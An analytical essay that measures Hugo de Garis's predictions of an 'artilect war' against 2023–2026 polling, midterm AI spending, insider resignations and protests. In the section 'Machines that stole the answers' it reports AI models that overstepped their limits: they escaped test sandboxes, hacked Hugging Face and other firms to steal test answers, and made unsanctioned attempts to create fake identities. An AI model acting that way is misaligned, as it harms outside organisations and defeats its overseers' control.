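AI was not the main issue for voters. The economy, healthcare and the war with Iran led the list in Saad's *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm* (2026). NBC's exit poll asked voters to pick the country's most important problem from six options that did not include AI, as the table in Adevărul's *Doi din trei americani dezaprobă activitatea lui Trump* (2026) shows. In a poll that the Center for AI Safety cites, 56 per cent called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress. But voters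 can call any number of issues major factors, and CBS News (2026) found that about nine in ten did so for government corruption and for the cost of living.

### Polls on machines that surpass us

Several polls have come closer to de Garis's question. In July 2023, YouGov asked about slowing AI and about threats to humanity, as Axios' *Exclusive poll* (2023) reported. The Future of Life Institute asked about superhuman AI in the autumn of 2025. ABC News, The Washington Post and Ipsos asked about extinction in October 2026, according to The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*. UA.News' *AI groups spent $15 million on US congressional elections* reports a CNBC survey about a pause.

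| Question | Who answered, and when | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Slow AI down or speed it up? | 1,001 people, July 2023 (YouGov) | 72% slow down, 8% speed up |
| Could AI eventually threaten the existence of the human race? | The same 1,001 people | About 75% yes |
| Should anyone develop superhuman AI? | 2,000 US adults, autumn 2025 (Future of Life Institute) | 64% said never, or not until it is proven safe and controllable |
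| How important is it that the government keeps AI under human control? | US adults, October 2026 (AP and NORC) | About 80% "extremely" or "very" |
| How high is the risk of human extinction from the growth of AI? | US adults, October 2026 (ABC, Post and Ipsos) | 33% "high" |
| Should companies pause advanced AI until Congress passes rules? | Registered voters, 2026 (CNBC) | 52% yes, 32% no |

In 2023, three-quarters of people saw AI as a possible threat to humanity, and in 2026, one-third saw a high risk. A person can think AI could eventually threaten humanity without thinking the risk is high, so these figures don't show that fear fell by half. The difference probably comes more from how the questions were worded than from three years of progress in AI.

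The 64 per cent who would forbid or postpone superhuman AI are not all Terrans either, because the figure includes people who would allow it once it was safe, and some of them could be cautious Cosmists. The institute also campaigns for a ban. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reported a September 2026 poll of 2,051 adults in which very few wanted to stop AI completely. Most thought the United States had to develop it faster than China, and they hoped for medical breakthroughs. They wanted companies to slow down but keep going, which fits neither of de Garis's two camps.

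### Do people worry because their own machines get smarter?

De Garis thought owners would become alarmed by watching their own machines improve, and some polling fits this. In Fox News' *Voters say go slow on AI development*, a survey of 1,001 registered voters in December 2025, those under 30 were three times as likely as those over 65 to use AI every month. The share of young voters who were very or extremely worried had risen by 13 points in two years, compared with seven points among all voters. So the heaviest users had become more worried, as he expected. But young people also have most of their careers ahead of them, so they would have reason to worry about jobs even if they had never used a chatbot.

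Other results count against his view. In the ABC poll, 57 per cent said AI was bad for society but only 49 per cent said it was bad for them personally. If people's fears came mainly from their own dealings with AI, we would expect the second figure to be at least as high. Many seem to find their own chatbot useful but worry about what AI will do elsewhere.

People also don't extrapolate from AI's progress the way de Garis's owners do. "The AI expectations gap" (Anthropic, October 2026) reported that 91 per cent of the Anthropic staff who responded expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, against 39 per cent of American adults. Yet the two groups largely agreed about what AI could already do. Anthropic's staff know about unreleased models, and they work for a company that benefits if people expect great things of it. OpenAI published its Navier–Stokes solution a few weeks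 after Anthropic polled the two groups, which suggests that the staff had the better forecast.

Extinction is a poor campaign message for getting people to act. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) tested messages on 1,063 people. Risks to jobs and children had the most potential to mobilise them, and existential risk did worst in every demographic group, according to the Centre for Future Generations. The order was similar in the ABC poll, where majorities saw a high risk of hacking (73 per cent), lost jobs (65 per cent) and people becoming unable to make decisions without AI (62 per cent), compared with 33 per cent for extinction.

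CBS found that people who expect AI to take jobs are more pessimistic about it in other ways too. Fear for jobs may make people more negative about AI in general, or a general dislike of AI may lead them to expect job losses. One poll isn't enough to tell which. Either way, an explanation of why AI became a political issue should probably start with work, which de Garis treated mainly as something robots would be useful for.

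### Machines that stole the answers

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking laboratories to stop training anything more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, but none of the leading laboratories did. That May the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The statement drew a lot of attention, but *From Catastrophic to Concrete* finds little strong evidence that it increased public interest.

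The best candidate for the accident that de Garis predicted came three years later. On 16 July 2026 Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models, announced that it had detected an autonomous cyberattack. Within days OpenAI admitted that its models were responsible. OpenAI had removed the models' safeguards and was testing their hacking skills in a sealed computing environment called a sandbox. The models broke out of the sandbox, reached the internet and hacked Hugging Face to steal the answers instead of solving one of the test problems. Nobody had told them to do this, and OpenAI took several days to notice. The models also got into at least one other company, Modal Labs, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

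Anthropic then reviewed its own tests and found that Claude models had broken into outside organisations as early as April. Its September report, "An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents", covers four such cases. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation, but a mistake in the set-up had connected them to the real internet. Anthropic still judged their behaviour misaligned, because they discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no attempt to hide their actions. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) reported that the UK AI Security Institute had recorded a further 19 unsanctioned actions in its own tests, including attempts to create fake online identities.

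These incidents match de Garis's prediction in one important way, because the machines did something harmful that nobody had asked for. But the damage was limited, and the OpenAI models behaved more like a student stealing an exam paper than like his network of artilects holding programmers to ransom. No one outside the companies involved could see the incidents happen.

Public opinion about the pace of AI hardly moved. The Center for AI Safety cites a survey published in June, before the break-ins became known, in which 63 per cent of Americans thought AI was advancing too quickly. In October, AP and NORC found that 64 per cent did. The wording of the questions may have differed, which could hide a small change but probably not widespread panic. The protests of 18 July can't have been a reaction to the break-ins, because OpenAI didn't admit its part until three days later. To measure the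 effect of the break-ins properly, a pollster would have needed to ask the same question just before and just after they became known.

De Garis could fairly reply that he expected this, since in his book people tolerate clever machines until one of them hurts somebody. But that means the summer of 2026 hasn't yet tested the main part of his story.

The people who did react quickly were those building AI. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said it was the first security breach he had felt "viscerally". On 28 July, employees of the leading laboratories published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, counted more than 1,200 signatures, including those of senior executives. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for "deliberately" pacing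 automated AI research, reasoning that no company or country could safely slow down alone. They wanted a slowdown to be possible if it became necessary, but they did not ask for a pause.

Two bills from that summer, each with a Republican and a Democratic sponsor, went further. The Frontier Act would let the government suspend work on a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk", and the AI Kill Switch Act would require developers to be able to shut their systems down.

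### Coxon's resignation

The narrower question reached a mass audience in September, when Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic after three years training models there and at OpenAI. He wrote in a post that the people building AI believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. *AISN #81* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes a surge of attention to AI risk over the following days, which grew when the heads of AI companies called for a slowdown. Within about a week the post had more than 170 million views, according to Understanding AI's *How a single tweet transformed the AI safety debate*, and the celebrity news site TMZ had asked Matt Damon about human extinction.

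Other researchers had resigned with similar warnings and got much less attention. Fortune (2026) reported 6.1 million views for Jan Leike's post on leaving OpenAI in 2024, and roughly a million in two days for Mrinank Sharma's on leaving Anthropic in February 2026. Sharma left before the break-ins and Coxon after them, so the break-ins may explain why Coxon's post got more attention. In a television interview carried by OPB, the journalist Amrith Ramkumar named them as one cause, along with the severity of Coxon's claims and his decision to quit the industry. Some of Coxon's colleagues also publicly agreed with him. Fortune (2026) reported that Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science team, put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at above 10 per cent. Sharma's and Coxon's posts differed in too many ways to tell how much of the attention was due to the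 break-ins.

Coxon's critics wanted evidence, and the journalist Taylor Lorenz accused him of "vagueposting" because he gave no specific examples of negligence that anyone could correct (Fortune, 2026). This is a reasonable objection to his charge that the companies act irresponsibly, but it weakens his claim about what AI developers believe less, since Hubinger confirmed that he believes it himself.

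Others share Sacks's suspicion of the companies' motives and say the companies also exaggerate the danger to raise their valuations. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) mentions this view but rejects it, because dozens of insiders had sounded increasingly frightened in private over several months. Private fear is better evidence of sincerity than a public statement, though sincere people can be wrong. In November, Axios' *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* reported that many employees no longer thought their companies' strongest internal models could be released safely. Some expected to fix the problem, and others thought training should stop.

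The events of 2026 are much closer to the early warning de Garis wanted from researchers than to his story of the robot owners. The public learned about the dangerous machines from the people who made them, and paid most attention when one of those people quit.

### AI money in the midterms

Two donor networks fought over AI in the 2026 elections. NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* reports that Public First, which wants stricter rules, spent more than $63 million, and Leading the Future, which wants lighter ones, spent at least $54 million.

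| | Public First | Leading the Future |
|---|---|---|
| Prominent backers | Anthropic, Dario Amodei | Marc Andreessen, Greg Brockman of OpenAI |
| Candidates for Congress backed | 17 | 48 |
| Elected | 10 (59%) | 41 (85%), with two races not yet called |

Leading the Future has the better percentage partly because it gave to many candidates in safe seats, so the comparison doesn't show which side voters preferred. Results were mixed in the contests where AI was a prominent issue. Transformer's *The AI midterms have already begun* reported in October 2025 that two state legislators known for AI safety laws, Scott Wiener of California and Alex Bores of New York, were running for the House. Wiener won. Bores lost his primary by 39 per cent to 35, even though his supporters in the AI industry spent about $15 million and his opponents in the industry spent about $8 million.

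Senator Jon Ossoff of Georgia raised extinction in his victory speech, saying that "tech titans build bunkers" while warning that their own machines might wipe us out. But he was attacking the rich as much as the machines, and the line would work nearly as well on a voter who had never worried about superintelligence.

New laws will be slow to follow. A spokesman for Leading the Future pointed out that a bill needs 60 votes in the Senate, which makes it much easier to block than to pass. Opinion on AI also doesn't split cleanly by party. About three-quarters of Democrats and half of Republicans think AI is developing too fast, and about four in ten Americans trust neither party to handle it.

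### Cosmists and Terrans today

Some people hold the view that de Garis called Cosmist, though they rarely use his word. In a 2023 talk called "AI Succession", the computer scientist Richard Sutton, a founder of the branch of AI in which machines learn from rewards, argued that people should prepare for machines to succeed us rather than resist it. Effective accelerationism, an online movement that started in 2022, declared early on that it had no particular allegiance to biology as the basis of intelligence.

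A person can expect machines to take over without welcoming it. Elon Musk, who runs the AI company xAI, has said that in the long term "AI's gonna be in charge", according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Extreme Risk Transparency Engagement* (2025). But he called AI humanity's biggest existential threat in 2014, and in 2024 he estimated a 10 to 20 per cent chance that it "goes bad".

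Most people who want AI to develop quickly have more ordinary reasons. President Trump opposes a slowdown because he thinks China would gain from it, and has called warnings about AI a "hoax". Mark Zuckerberg of Meta argues that it would be dangerous to let fear of AI justify an extreme concentration of power. Neither is defending the right of machines to replace us, so de Garis's phrase "creeping Cosmism" describes this attitude better than "Cosmism" does.

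De Garis's Terrans would not build artilects on any condition, so the label fits the supporters of Sanders and Casar's bill for a permanent ban. It fits less well for the larger number of people who would accept superintelligence on some condition, such as the signatories of the Statement on Superintelligence. PauseAI, a campaign group, wants a global treaty to pause the most advanced AI development, and some newly elected progressives, including Abdul El-Sayed of Michigan, also favour a pause.

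Humans First is not a Terran party, despite its name. It would let each community decide whether to allow data centres rather than ban them nationally. It objects that AI companies have too much power over people, whereas Terrans fear that the companies will lose power to their machines.

The biggest problem for de Garis's scheme, in which the two sides disagree about values, is that some people build AI while fearing it. Hubinger and the head of PauseAI seem to agree that extinction would be a catastrophe and could happen soon, but they disagree about tactics. The Center for AI Safety describes a debate over whether to persuade developers to stop or to make sure the most responsible ones stay in the lead. People who differ over tactics can change sides when the facts change, as Coxon did. That doesn't make the machines safer, but it makes a war of extermination between the two sides less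 likely.

Anthropic's position resembles that of de Garis, who sympathizes with both sides. The company builds some of the most capable models in the world and helps pay for the campaigns of candidates who want to restrict them.

### Threats and violence

De Garis predicted sabotage, assassinations and burning robot factories, but the violence has been on a much smaller scale. In November 2025 OpenAI told staff to stay inside its San Francisco offices because it believed a man previously associated with the protest group Stop AI had made a threat. Stop AI said it was committed to non-violence. In April 2026 an attacker threw a petrol bomb at Altman's home in the same city, and police arrested a suspect. These crimes and alleged crimes are serious and may justify bodyguards for executives, but they are the acts of individuals, and other industries with prominent executives have had to deal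 with similar ones. The 142 protests in July better represent how most opponents of the AI industry behave.

### De Garis's predictions scored

Some of de Garis's predictions were much easier than others, so simply counting how many came true would be misleading. Predicting that people would worry about intelligent machines was easier than giving a date and a dollar figure for the size of the market. Several verdicts also depend on whether today's neural networks, which engineers did not copy from the brain, count as the "artificial brains" he meant.

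| Prediction | Verdict in December 2026 | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| People become alarmed before machines get really smart | Right | In 2023, when the best models managed tasks of a few minutes, 72% already wanted AI slowed down |
| The alarm comes from watching machines at home catch up | Mostly wrong | Jobs, data centres and warnings from insiders have mattered more |
| Politicians take up the subject once it is popular | Right | Their positions on data centres shifted quickly in line with public opinion |
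| Governments do nothing until something goes wrong | Wrong | The EU, California and New York passed laws before the break-ins of 2026 |
| Early warnings sound like crying wolf | Partly right | The resignations before Coxon's drew far less attention, but most people were already worried |
| Machines do serious harm, and the public demands a ban | Too early to say | The break-ins did limited damage, and very few people want AI stopped completely |
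| The United Nations tries to ban artilects above a safe level | Too early to say | Campaigners have proposed treaties, but no government is close to agreeing one |
| Most people side with the Terrans when it matters | Too early to say | Most want AI slower and under human control, which falls short of never building it |
| New parties form around the question | Wrong so far | Both main American parties contain people on each side |
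| Terrans attack companies and kill their leaders | Mostly wrong so far | There have been isolated threats and attacks, but no organised campaign |
| Laboratories are a decade or more ahead of public awareness | Wrong | Anthropic's staff and the public largely agree on what AI can already do |
| The debate is on everyone's mind within a few years of 2001, or mainstream by 2014 | Wrong | It reached a mass audience between 2023 and 2026 |
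| The market for brain-based computers passes $1 trillion by 2020 | Wrong | No such market existed |
| Artificial brains are among the biggest industries by 2030 | Probably right | AI already is, if neural networks count |
| The climbing time starts no earlier than about 2030 | Wrong | METR's time horizons grew from 30 seconds to about 12 hours between 2022 and early 2026 |
| Runaway growth is about 50 years away from 2001 | Too early to say | Some forecasters now expect it within a few years |
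| A global government by mid-century, and an artilect war late in the century | Too early to say | Neither date has come |
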